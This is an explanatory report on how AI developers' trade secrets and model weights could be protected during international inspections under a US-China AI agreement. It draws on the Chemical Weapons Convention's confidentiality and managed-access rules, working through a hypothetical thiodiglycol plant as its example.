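# Protecting trade secrets and model weights during international inspections

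## What is secret inside an AI developer, and who might inspect it?

In an international inspection, outsiders visit a site to check whether a state is keeping an agreement. Inspectors have visited chemical plants, nuclear facilities and missile bases for decades, and the owners have usually had secrets unrelated to cheating, such as a recipe, a customer list or the design of a weapon that the treaty allowed. An agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI) would create the same problem for companies whose main assets are computer files and unpublished know-how. Inspectors would need enough information to judge compliance, but the companies would want to keep everything else secret.

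### What a team would meet in a data centre

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to cap the size of AI training runs, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, have proposed. The two governments have set the cap at 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A team of inspectors, several of them foreign, arrives at a data centre. The company has declared 10,000 advanced chips there and says that no training run at the site exceeded the cap.

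The team first calculates how quickly the chips could pass the cap. A chip of the Nvidia H100 class performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Ten thousand of them, working at 40 per cent of that rate, perform 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> a second and would pass the cap in about 29 days. The company could therefore have broken the rule several times since the last visit. It says most of the chips were serving customers during those months. To check this, the team has to find out what the chips were doing, which involves the company's secrets.

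*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight schemes for international AI agreements, seven of which include on-site inspectors. Six include challenge inspections, which a state can demand when it suspects a violation, and three would rerun declared computations. The strictest regime it describes gives inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, along with cameras, power meters and network monitors. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the exact rule matters less than one might expect, because for most rules much of the work is identifying which models, data and code the developer used so that someone can test them.

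The model itself is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without having paid to train it. A foreign state probably has the most to gain from a copy, since it can use the model for espionage or cyberattacks and doesn't have to explain to customers or a court where it came from. A rival company would run a legal risk if it sold the stolen model openly, but it could study the model in private. Criminals could try to remove the model's safeguards. All of them could start using a copied file immediately, so losing the file is worse than having a secret process described to them.

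The training code is the software that produced the weights, and it contains many of the company's algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for building or training models, such as a way of ordering the data or of keeping a long training run from failing. A skilled visitor could remember many of these and write them down later. Rival developers would gain most from them because they already have the staff and chips to use them, and a state may want them for its own developers. The value of these secrets is debatable. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concedes that Chinese researchers will probably discover most American technical secrets on their own eventually, but holds that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. If that is right, an inspection regime has to protect each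 algorithmic secret only until the rest of the field catches up.

Training data would interest rival developers too, who could copy how the company chose and cleaned it. Copyright holders might want it more, as evidence that the company used their work. The prompts and documents that customers send to a model are the customers' own secrets, and the customers never agreed to an inspection. An intelligence service would value this user data highly. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume for planning purposes that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work, so a data centre may hold personal, corporate and state secrets at once.

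An inspector could learn sensitive information from the building itself. The number of chips and the way the company has wired them together would help a competing developer or cloud provider, as well as a military planner who wants to know how much computing power a country has and how to disable it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that facts as basic as location and computing capacity could reveal other strategic information. Details of the guards, the cameras, and the barriers between the weights and the internet have little value in themselves, but they are the first thing a thief planning a break-in would want. An inspector who takes no files may therefore still learn how someone else could steal them.

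### Trade secrets and state secrets

Much of this material qualifies as a trade secret. The most widely shared definition stands in Article 39 of TRIPS, the intellectual-property agreement of the WTO, the World Trade Organization. Information qualifies under three conditions:

- people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it;
- it has commercial value because it is secret;
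- the person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The resulting protection is weaker than a patent. A patent holder publishes the invention and in return gets exclusive rights for at least twenty years from filing. The holder of a trade secret can only prevent others from getting or using the information "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices", which covers breach of contract and breach of confidence, among other things. A competitor who works out the same method independently has done nothing wrong. Once the method is common knowledge in the field, the first condition fails and the protection lapses, no matter who disclosed it. A court can order the person responsible to pay damages, but it cannot make the method secret again.

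Companies worry about disclosing secrets even to a regulator that has no interest in competing with them. Showing a secret to one official who owes a duty of confidence does not make it generally known, but it could spread afterwards if the official's report circulates among governments or the official takes a job with a rival. A company that handed over its code without any confidentiality terms might also struggle to show that it had taken reasonable steps to keep the code secret.

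Article 39 of TRIPS obliges governments to protect undisclosed data that companies must submit to them, but only if it is test data for the approval of medicines or farm chemicals that contain new chemical entities. Even then, governments may disclose the data where necessary to protect the public. The rule does not cover the logs of a training run, so an AI agreement would need its own confidentiality terms, like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex.

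Only the government can release a national-security secret, whatever the company that holds it would prefer, whereas the owner of a commercial secret can license it, waive it or accept money for its loss. No sum in damages makes up for a military advantage that has passed to an adversary. A weights file can be both kinds of secret, because the company earns its revenue from the model and the government may regard the same model as part of the country's defences. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took roughly that view in November 2026, when he described the technological lead of American laboratories as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). An inspection would then need permission from both the company and its government, and the government could refuse to let the inspectors in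 even if the company was content with the safeguards.

### Provers and verifiers

Harack and colleagues call the two parties to an inspection the prover and the verifier. The prover tries to show that it is complying, and the verifier examines the evidence and draws its own conclusions. Under a reciprocal agreement, each state plays both roles. AI complicates the prover's role because the state would sign the agreement, but a private company would hold most of the evidence and would stand to lose by showing it.

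Harack and colleagues describe a transparency-security tradeoff between prover and verifier, in which a state may believe that the openness it needs to demonstrate compliance will make it less secure. They regard this as the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine. In a data centre, stronger evidence of compliance tends to expose more secrets. A count of the chips shows whether the building could have broken the cap, but a rival can also use it to learn something about national capacity. Power records narrow down what the chips were doing, and they also suggest when the company trained its last big model. Inspecting the training code would settle most of the remaining questions, but it would reveal the company's training methods.

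A cap on training makes the tension worse, because the prover has to show that something did not happen. Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into checking that declared uses of computing power obey the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. For the second check, the verifier has to account for the use of every known AI data centre and look for hidden ones. Inspectors therefore need to know enough about software unrelated to the cap, such as a bank's fraud detector or an army's logistics software, to rule it out.

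Some writers think technology can reduce the tradeoff. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on national-security law, describes how one party can run an agreed program on its private data and show the other only the result, with assurance that the right program ran on the right data. Dong goes further in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and says that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data.

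The UN board is more cautious about the hardware. It says that the confidential-computing features of recent chips would probably not withstand every state-level attacker. It reports a wide range of expert estimates for developing verification hardware that rival states could rely on, from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. Baker and colleagues also expect that a determined state could get around methods based on chips and sensors until research advances considerably. For now, a government deciding whether to admit inspectors has to assume that some of what the inspectors need to see could leak.

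### Who the inspectors might be

How much a leak matters depends on whom the inspector works for. The usual models are two standing international bodies. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, including at ordinary industrial plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Their inspectors come from many countries and answer to the organisation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points out that both bodies also support their members' peaceful use of the technology, so states get something in return for accepting inspections. Inspectors can also work for a rival state. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors went to Soviet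 missile sites and Soviet inspectors to American ones. Each side had to assume that whatever the visitors saw would reach the other government, so it limited where they could go, knowing that its own inspectors would face the same limits. When the inspectors work for an international body, the host worries instead that one of them may also be secretly working for a government.

The IAEA conducts treaty-based inspections in China alongside two Chinese nuclear authorities. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, suggests this arrangement as a precedent. It is encouraging evidence that international inspectors could get access to AI developers, but it is less informative about whether secrets could be protected, since a civilian reactor holds nothing that resembles a weights file.

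Inspectors need not come from abroad or from a government. Some AI companies already admit outside assessors voluntarily, including a few embedded evaluators with access close to an employee's. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as deployable today and as the method with the strongest precedent. It also notes that inspections take a great deal of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. It rates the most demanding level of AI auditing, which combines short-notice visits with destructive tests of hardware samples and monitoring for active deception, as not yet feasible.

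### The diplomatic position in December 2026

No agreement between the United States and China provides for AI inspections. The current talks date back to the summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September, Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national-security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty, and that the American side kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Days later, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that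 nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement to establish minimum guardrails. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global AI rules there, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. The most specific commitment came from Bessent, who said, according to AsiaOne, that both leaders want a human involved in any major military action. This promise is among the hardest to check. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited today and still limited after five years of serious effort. They consider rules on computation in data centres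 unverifiable today but verifiable after the same five years of effort.

So far, people outside government have done most of the preparation for inspections. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American policy institute, cites the letter and recommends that the US government use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. On 24 November, Chinese and Western scholars published a study of the options, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The study calls for further research and testing, involving public authorities and industry, to find arrangements that both countries could accept. Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

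## What does the Chemical Weapons Convention promise a company that is inspected?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the closest existing model for sending international inspectors into private companies. Its rules for protecting what inspectors learn are in a separate part of the treaty, the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, or Confidentiality Annex. The annex's 23 paragraphs are as binding as the rest of the treaty. Their protections are promised to governments, though, and a company benefits from most of them only through its own government.

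Suppose an American company makes thiodiglycol, a solvent for inks and dyes that is also a raw material for mustard gas. The company must declare its annual production. It would like to keep that figure from competitors, and it cares even more about protecting the diagram of its production process. The regime handles the figure and the diagram differently.

### From the plant to The Hague

The company sends its declaration to its own government rather than to the OPCW. In the United States, it goes to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. Under its *Confidential Business Information* regulation, BIS automatically treats many entries on the forms as confidential, including the production figures for chemicals of this kind. To protect anything else, such as a description in an attachment, the company has to identify it and explain how disclosure would probably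 harm the company competitively.

The first risk of a leak is therefore in the company's own country. Tanzman and Kellman (2000), in *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration*, warned that laws giving the public access to government records could expose company secrets unless they made an exception. The US Congress had already made one in 1998. Section 6744 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code (*Foreign Relations and Intercourse*) exempts confidential business information collected for the Convention from freedom-of-information requests. An official who knowingly leaks it faces up to five years in prison. Tanzman and Kellman found maximum sentences of two years in Britain and ten in South Africa for similar offences.

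The American exemption has gaps. The government must give the information to a congressional committee if the committee's chair or senior minority member asks for it in writing, and it can use the information to enforce other laws. It can also publish a company's secret if it decides that doing so is in the national interest. Before publishing, it must normally give the company 30 days' notice, and a hearing if the company objects, but it can skip the notice if national security or law enforcement requires.

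The information the government passes on should be limited, because the OPCW may demand only the minimum it needs to do its job. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* interprets this to mean that the OPCW may not request, collect or keep unnecessary information. Guidance from the OPCW (2008) asked governments to deliver confidential declarations by hand rather than by email, post, courier or fax. An accredited diplomat was to make an appointment and bring the papers to a particular room at headquarters, where two members of staff would check the diplomat's identity card and receive the papers. The OPCW (2017) has since revised its Policy on Confidentiality, which also provides for secure email and file transfer.

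### Three levels of secrecy

Information counts as confidential if the state that supplied it says so. The Director-General, who heads the OPCW, can also treat it as confidential if a leak could damage that state or the working of the treaty. A company cannot classify information itself. The OPCW's confidentiality policy defines three levels by how much harm a leak would do to a government, a company or the treaty. The American government marks all the facility information in its declarations as "protected", the middle level.

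| Level | Harm from a leak | Typical contents | Handling at the OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to the interests of a state or company | Routine confidential letters, general reports on verification | Staff need a work-related reason to see it, and the OPCW logs each access |
| Protected | Possibly substantial damage | Unpublished information about production processes, inspection reports | As above, and permission must refer to the person's particular duties |
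| Highly protected | Serious damage to national security or commercial secrecy | Chemical samples, process diagrams, detailed customer lists | As above, with written permission case by case; a second, senior official must normally approve copying, and every copy has a number |

A state can classify its declarations at any of the three levels. The level determines how carefully the OPCW handles a document, but does not by itself determine who may read it. People inside the organisation get access only if their work requires it, regardless of seniority. The annex, however, entitles each member government to the data it needs to be sure that the others are complying, including the annual declarations. The OPCW must provide these data whatever their classification.

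The thiodiglycol producer's annual figure could therefore reach the governments of countries where its competitors operate. Those governments must protect it at the level the American government chose, and generally at least as well as they protect comparable secrets of their own. They must also explain their precautions if the OPCW asks, but the OPCW still depends largely on their word. This is a weakness for a company whose competitors could learn a lot from its output figures, and the OPCW cannot remove it by handling the figures carefully at its own headquarters.

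### Choosing and binding the inspectors

The American government learns the inspectors' names long before a visit. Under the Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (the Verification Annex), the OPCW sends every member state a list of proposed inspectors with their nationalities, ranks and qualifications. A state has 30 days from acknowledging the list to refuse anyone on it, without giving a reason. It can later object to someone it had accepted, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the OPCW has announced an inspection, the state cannot remove anyone from that team, so it cannot delay the visit by objecting to the inspectors.

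A government could use this right to refuse every inspector from a country it distrusts, but it must accept enough people for the OPCW to rotate its teams. If refusals leave too few, the Director-General can take the matter to the Executive Council, a body of member states. A company that suspects an inspector of links to a competitor has no veto and would have to persuade its government to object.

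The Confidentiality Annex also covers office staff who read declarations and reports in The Hague. The OPCW must tell a state at least 30 days before it clears any employee to see confidential information about activities in that state. For inspectors, the list of their names serves as this notice. The annex does not give states a right to refuse office staff as they can refuse inspectors, even though an analyst at headquarters may see information from many plants.

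Inspectors and other staff must not disclose confidential information to unauthorised people, even after they leave the organisation, and the annex sets no end date for this duty. Each employee also signs a personal secrecy agreement that covers the period of employment and the five years afterwards. The BIS regulation describes the whole duty as lasting five years after employment, which is narrower than the treaty text. The difference could matter because a chemical process can stay valuable for much longer than five years. Under the OPCW's policy, the personal agreement might support legal action against a leaker, but that support may be gone by the sixth year after employment.

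Inspectors also have much the same immunity as diplomats while they are in the country, and they keep it afterwards for their official acts. The host cannot arrest them or search their papers, and they may send messages to headquarters in code. Without this immunity, a government could seize evidence of a violation or detain the inspector who found it. But it also means that neither the company's lawyers nor the local police can check an inspector's notebook at the airport.

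### During the visit

At the plant, inspectors must be as unintrusive as their task allows. The government can point out equipment, documents or areas that are sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection, and the company may cover them up. In the United States, the company tells the government's escorts which information is confidential. If the inspectors see any of it, the escorts arrange for the OPCW to treat it as "protected" or "highly protected".

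The Verification Annex gives the host a good deal of control over how information leaves the site:

- **Interviews** take place in front of government representatives, who can object to a question as irrelevant. If the team leader insists, the team puts the question in writing, and it can record any refusal in its report.
- **Photographs** are the work of the host's own people, at the inspectors' request. Each side keeps a copy.
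- **Samples** also normally come from the host's staff, who can keep a portion. The inspectors analyse them on site where possible.

A sample sent to an outside laboratory carries more risk, because the analysis might reveal something about the company's product that has nothing to do with weapons. At least two laboratories have to analyse the sample, and the OPCW's policy requires them to sign secrecy agreements and return or destroy what is left.

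The inspectors may need the company's process diagram to judge whether the plant could make something other than what the company has declared. They can read it during the visit and leave it there. The Confidentiality Annex allows such papers to stay "under lock and key" at the plant, and under the policy, highly sensitive papers are expected to stay there in most inspections. The OPCW then has no copy that could be lost or stolen, and the next team can consult the same diagram. This is probably the regime's strongest protection for the most valuable documents, because it doesn't depend on anyone's discretion after the inspectors leave.

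Inspectors will also notice things unrelated to compliance, which the annex forbids them to record. If a camera or instrument captures such information anyway, they may not share it even with the rest of the team, and must return it or destroy it under the host's supervision. The policy's definition of information is broad enough to include chemical traces on clothing, so inspectors may have to leave personal belongings outside, change clothes or clean their instruments before they go. As a last resort, equipment can stay at the plant. These measures can't remove what inspectors remember, such as the temperature on a gauge, so the company has to rely on their duty of silence to protect it.

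If the company's government and the inspectors disagree about whether a fact is relevant to compliance, they have to consult. If the inspectors still consider it relevant, the government cannot keep it out of the preliminary findings. Without this rule, a state could hide evidence of a weapons programme by calling it a trade secret. The rule also means that a genuine trade secret can end up in the findings over the company's objections.

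### The report and the archive

Within 24 hours of finishing the inspection, the team meets the host to go through its preliminary findings. It hands them over in writing, with a list of samples and copies of the other material it plans to take away. Under the policy, information the state regards as confidential may leave the site only if the state consents or has received a copy. The host should therefore know exactly what the OPCW has on file about the plant. If a secret later appears elsewhere, that record would help investigators work out whether it could have come from the inspection.

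The inspectors have ten days to write their final report, which may contain only facts relevant to compliance. The government can add comments before the report goes to the Director-General, which must happen within 30 days of the inspection. If findings must be shared outside the OPCW and the inspected state, the organisation must first make them less sensitive where necessary. For instance, a statement that the plant's production matched its declaration would not need to mention how the company ran the reaction.

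The OPCW uses codes in its archive so that, as far as possible, documents do not directly identify the plants they describe. It logs who has had access to confidential files and regularly audits the computer records. Information stays confidential indefinitely unless the state that supplied it has set an end date, and the OPCW needs that state's written consent to lower the classification. A company's process should therefore not become public through a routine release of old files, although a government could agree to release information that the company still wanted to protect.

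### What happens after a leak

If the company finds a foreign competitor using its process and suspects an inspector, it would first have to convince the American government to make an allegation, because the company's own allegation does not oblige the Director-General to investigate. The Director-General must also investigate without a state's allegation if there are reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken the rules. An unauthorised disclosure is a breach even if accidental and harmless. Breaking the handling rules in a way that creates a clear risk of disclosure is also a violation, even if nothing is disclosed.

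The Director-General begins with a preliminary review of the allegation. If there is a case to answer, the OPCW can suspend the suspect or restrict their access to information during the inquiry. Investigators can interview staff and consult companies that the governments concerned have nominated. If they have not finished within three months, the Director-General should issue a progress report. The full final report goes only to those directly involved, including the state that made the allegation and any employee it implicates. Other governments can ask for a version without the confidential details.

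Current employees face discipline under the staff rules. Former employees can receive a written reprimand, be banned from working for the OPCW again, or lose financial entitlements such as those in its provident fund. These modest penalties for former employees might not deter someone who could sell a valuable industrial process.

A heavier penalty would have to come from a national court, and the Director-General would first have to waive the inspector's immunity. The policy reserves waivers for serious breaches where the investigation has established who was responsible and the leak has caused damage. A country must also have jurisdiction and a law that covers the breach. The OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Expert Group on Confidentiality Eighth Report* (1995) left the problem of national jurisdiction for further study, and the 2017 policy still leaves governments to settle it case by case.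 Few cases have arisen that could clarify the question, and *Los privilegios e inmunidades de la Organización* (2015) describes almost no legal conflicts over the organisation's immunities.

If the breach involves both a state and the OPCW, their dispute can go to the Confidentiality Commission, though a company cannot bring a case itself. Governments nominate the commission's 20 members, four from each of the treaty's five regional groups, but the members serve in a personal capacity. They may be experts in areas such as the chemical industry, data security or international law. The commission tries mediation first. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. It can issue a binding decision when two states in a dispute have agreed to arbitration, but the rules do not provide for one in a dispute between a state and the OPCW.

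### Who compensates the company?

Paragraph 22 of the Confidentiality Annex exempts the OPCW from liability for any breach of confidentiality by its staff. The experts who drafted the confidentiality policy in 1995 discussed compensation, noted that nobody had made a further proposal, and recommended more study. The revised policy still leaves compensation to national governments, so a company's chance of recovering its losses depends on the country it is in.

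The United States has a detailed answer in section 6713 of the U.S. Code. When an OPCW inspector takes or reveals a company's property without compensation, American law treats the act as the US government's own. The company can then claim from its government as if the government had taken a piece of its land. For the thiodiglycol producer, a claim would go as follows:

1. The company notifies the State Department, which handles the Convention for the United States, at least a year before it files its claim.
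2. During that year, the department pursues diplomatic and other remedies, including those in the Convention.
3. If these fail, the company sues in the Court of Federal Claims, a court that hears claims for money against the government. Claims of up to $10,000 can go to an ordinary federal district court instead.
4. The company presents enough evidence to support a finding that an OPCW official or inspector disclosed or took its proprietary information without authorisation.
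5. The burden of proof then passes to the government, which has to disprove the claim.

The government cannot use sovereign immunity, the rule that normally protects a state from being sued without its consent, as a defense. The company can also sue for damages in a federal district court if the inspector committed a wrong such as misappropriating a trade secret. The company has to give a year's notice only for claims that the government took property.

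These terms are generous, since American taxpayers would be compensating companies for the misconduct of foreign officials whom their government does not employ. Many claims could still fail at step 4, because the best evidence would probably be in The Hague or with the foreign competitor, and the inspector's papers are immune from search. The American government might have the OPCW's full investigation report, but it would also be the defendant. The statute allows the court to consider whether the technology has emerged elsewhere a reasonable time after the inspection. The company can therefore use circumstantial evidence, although the competitor may reply that it worked out the process independently.

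After the US government compensates a company for a leak, it is supposed to recover the money. It must impose sanctions for at least ten years on the foreign inspector responsible and on any foreign company that knowingly helped or encouraged the leak. These sanctions include bans on arms sales, bank loans and exports of controlled technology. A foreign government that knowingly helped or encouraged the leak faces at least five years of sanctions, but the President can waive these on national-security grounds. Full compensation can lead to early suspension of the sanctions. An OPCW employee whose deliberate leak has made the United States liable also loses the right to enter the country. The injured company can separately sue foreign people or businesses that acquired or used its information.

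These measures may deter a competitor that sells to American customers or needs American banks. They would matter less to an intelligence service, and a President might well waive sanctions on a major power to protect a larger negotiation. Criminal law is also limited. Section 6744 extends the American confidentiality rules to OPCW staff, but Tanzman and Kellman pointed out that a country can punish those staff only if the organisation waives their immunity.

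Other members of the Convention need not follow the American example. Tanzman and Kellman found that many countries treat confidential business information as property, so the government must pay if it takes it, while others rely on contract law or rules against unfair competition. They also found that the main intellectual-property treaties had no specific procedure for disputes arising from the Convention. In a country with weak laws, a company whose secret process leaked could have claims only against a foreign competitor it might never identify and an inspector it could not sue without the Director-General's permission.

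## How does an inspected site hide what inspectors do not need to see?

Since compensation for a leak is so uncertain, a company does better to keep its secrets out of the inspectors' sight. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for this through managed access, in which the host and the inspectors negotiate limits on what the team sees and does at a site, on condition that the host still demonstrates compliance. The most detailed rules are in Part X of the Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces. Part X governs inspections that one state demands because it suspects another of cheating.

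### The permitted measures

Paragraph 48 lists seven measures that a host may take to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The list is open-ended, so a host can propose others.

Staff can remove sensitive documents from the offices before the inspectors come in. They can also cover displays, stores and equipment, including computers, which is called shrouding. They can log off the computers and turn off any device that shows data. In a chemical plant, these steps hide fairly little that inspectors need to see. Turning off a control-room screen might hide the temperature that gives the company its good yields, but it doesn't change the chemicals in the pipes.

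Chemical samples could reveal more than a computer screen. A modern laboratory instrument can separate a mixture and record a characteristic pattern for each ingredient. A competitor's chemist with the full record could look for additives, impurities and traces of catalyst, and might work out the process from them. The host may therefore restrict the analysis to whether the chemicals on the Chemical Weapons Convention's three lists (called schedules), or the substances they break down into, are present. Researchers have applied the same idea to nuclear warheads, with devices that show only yes or no. The restriction protects the company only if the instrument doesn't store the full record, so the host has reason to check the instrument as well as the result.

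A host that does not want to open a whole site can offer random selective access. The two sides agree on a number or percentage of buildings, and the inspectors choose which ones to enter. They can use the same method for the rooms inside a sensitive building. Suppose a building has 20 similar rooms and the inspectors may open five. If four of the rooms contain illegal equipment, the inspectors have a 72 per cent chance of opening at least one of them. If only one room does, the chance falls to 25 per cent. The method is therefore much better at finding a violation spread across several rooms than one that fits into a single room.

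In exceptional cases, the host may admit only individual inspectors to parts of the site. This reduces the number of people who could leak what is there, but the rest of the team then has to rely on one colleague's account, which the host could dispute and nobody else could confirm.

### What the host owes in return

A host that limits access to a place, activity or information must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in another way. The same duty applies to anything the host has covered. Part X suggests lifting part of a cover, or letting the inspectors look into a closed room from its entrance.

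The wording leaves the host considerable discretion. The host decides whether to lift a cover, and the two sides may disagree about what counts as a reasonable effort. The host must allow as much access as it can, but it may take account of its constitutional rules on property and searches and do what is necessary to protect national security. It may not use any of these grounds to hide a violation. If the inspectors suspect that it is doing so, they cannot force access. They can only report how much access and cooperation they received, and whether it was enough for them to do their job. A host that covers too much could therefore keep its secrets but remain under suspicion after the inspection.

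Earlier arms treaties had similar rules, which Greco (1991) compared in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the host had to show that a covered object was not a banned missile, for instance by partly uncovering, measuring or weighing it. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe let the host keep inspectors away from any container with at least one dimension under two metres. The host could also refuse access to larger covered objects, but then had to declare whether they contained weapons limited by the treaty.

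Those rules work because missiles and tanks are big. An inspector who knows the length of a covered object may be able to rule out a missile without learning anything else about it. A dangerous chemical can be in a vessel of any size, so inspectors at a chemical plant depend much more on samples and records.

### Routine and challenge inspections

Most companies will only ever face routine inspections, in which the OPCW checks a site that its government has declared. FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, an advisory that the law firm Pillsbury Madison & Sutro wrote for American companies in 1997, gives the notice periods. A site with Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous, gets 24 hours' notice. A site with Schedule 2 chemicals, such as the thiodiglycol producer, gets 48 hours, and one with Schedule 3 chemicals gets 120.

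Some of these sites have a facility agreement, which settles most questions about secrecy before inspectors arrive. Under the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex, the agreement must specify which areas inspectors may enter, how they take and analyse samples, which records they may read and where confidential papers stay.

Any member state can accuse another and request a challenge inspection. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre, explains that the inspection can take place at any facility in the accused state, declared or undeclared. The host may learn the location only 12 hours before the team lands. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees. A company with no connection to chemical weapons could therefore be inspected without a facility agreement to protect it.

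Nobody from the accusing or the accused state may serve on the inspection team, but the accusing state may send an observer. The observer can go wherever the host allows and can contact the accusing state's embassy throughout the inspection. The inspectors must keep the observer informed of their findings. A company whose main foreign competitor is in the accusing country may worry more about the observer than about the inspectors, who work for the OPCW and owe it a duty of secrecy.

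No member state requested a challenge inspection from 1997, when the Convention entered into force, to July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Governments instead asked the organisation for other kinds of mission, including in Syria, Ukraine and Britain. Uzumcu (2024), a former head of the OPCW, recalled that reports of chemical attacks in Syria should normally have led to a challenge inspection, but no member was willing to ask for one.

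The possibility of a challenge inspection came up again in 2026, after allegations that Sudan's army had used chlorine as a weapon, which Sudan denies. The National (2026) reported in September that any member could request one and that Sudan could not simply refuse it. At the end of November, allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) was still reporting calls for clarification and a transparent investigation.

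The OPCW trains its inspectors for challenge inspections, but its 2025 update gives no example of a host using Part X to protect secrets against a real accusation. The measures in paragraph 48 look sensible and most cost little, but how well they would work with an angry or guilty host is still unknown.

### Trial inspections and time to prepare

The closest substitute for experience is the trial inspections that governments held at their own sites while negotiating the Convention. Britain tried random selective access at four military facilities. Greco reports that Britain concluded inspectors could do their work even at highly sensitive sites, such as stores of nuclear weapons, without learning secrets. Other trials found that modern instruments could help inspectors check ammunition depots without revealing sensitive information. The United States twice tested an approach proposed by East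 Germany, in which inspectors start with the least intrusive checks and go further only if the results leave doubts. Under Part X, inspectors must now work in roughly this way wherever possible.

These results are encouraging but should be discounted somewhat, because Britain was judging a method it had proposed, at sites it controlled, and nobody had accused it of anything. Several trial reports said that cooperation between inspectors and site staff was fundamental to solving confidentiality problems quickly, but a challenge inspection would probably begin with much less goodwill.

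Cooperation matters partly because the host has to decide quickly what to cover. The time available depends on the type of site and on whether the host accepts the perimeter that the accusing state has drawn around the area to be searched. The table uses the shortest notice and the longest delays that Part X permits.

| Stage | Declared industrial plant | Undeclared site, perimeter in dispute |
|---|---|---|
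| Host learns the location | 12 hours before the team lands | 12 hours before the team lands |
| Team reaches the site | Up to 24 hours after landing | Up to 36 hours after landing |
| Team gets inside | After a briefing of up to 3 hours | Up to 108 hours after landing |
| Total time to prepare | About 39 hours | About 120 hours |

An honest company could do a lot to protect its secrets in 39 hours if it already knew where they were. The advisory on FindLaw recommends identifying confidential papers and equipment well before any inspection and separating the material inspectors will need from the material they won't. It also recommends training a guide at each site and sending a company representative with every group if the inspection team splits up. A company that waited until the notice arrived to start this work might cover the obvious things but miss others, such as a whiteboard in a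 meeting room.

A dishonest host can use the same hours to remove evidence. To limit this, Part X requires the host to start recording vehicle exits from the site no later than 12 hours after the team lands. Up to 24 hours can therefore pass between the notice and the first record. Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they watch the exits and can search departing vehicles under managed access, but they may not search people or their private cars. These gaps may be tolerable for chemical weapons, because a host would struggle to remove a reactor in a day and residues are hard to clean out of pipes and soil.

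### A plant with a secret catalyst

Suppose a secret catalyst keeps the thiodiglycol producer's costs low, and a foreign government accuses the plant of making mustard gas. The OPCW sends a team for a challenge inspection. The company wants to hide what the catalyst is, how much of it goes into the reactor and how often staff replace it.

Before the team enters, staff lock away the recipe sheets and switch off the screens that show the reaction conditions. They cover the drums in the catalyst store, including the labels, because a supplier's name and product number could be enough to identify the contents. They also cover the unit that feeds the catalyst into the reactor. The reactor itself, the pipes, the storage tanks and the waste treatment plant stay in view, because the inspectors need to see whether the site could make and handle a chemical weapon.

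The inspectors ask for samples from the reactor outlet, a product tank and the waste drain. The company's staff take them, and the two sides agree that the analysis will cover only listed chemicals and their breakdown products. The test will detect thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical that also forms when mustard gas reacts with water. Finding it means little at this plant, so the inspectors look for mustard gas itself and for other traces that the declared process would not leave. The catalyst doesn't appear in the results, even if some has washed into the drain.

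Next, the inspectors compare quantities, which they can do without knowing anything about the catalyst. Say the company has declared that it made 500 tonnes of thiodiglycol this year. Its purchases of raw materials fit that figure, it has sold 470 tonnes, and its tanks hold 30 tonnes more than they did a year earlier. If it had sold only 430 tonnes, the inspectors would want to know what had happened to the missing 40.

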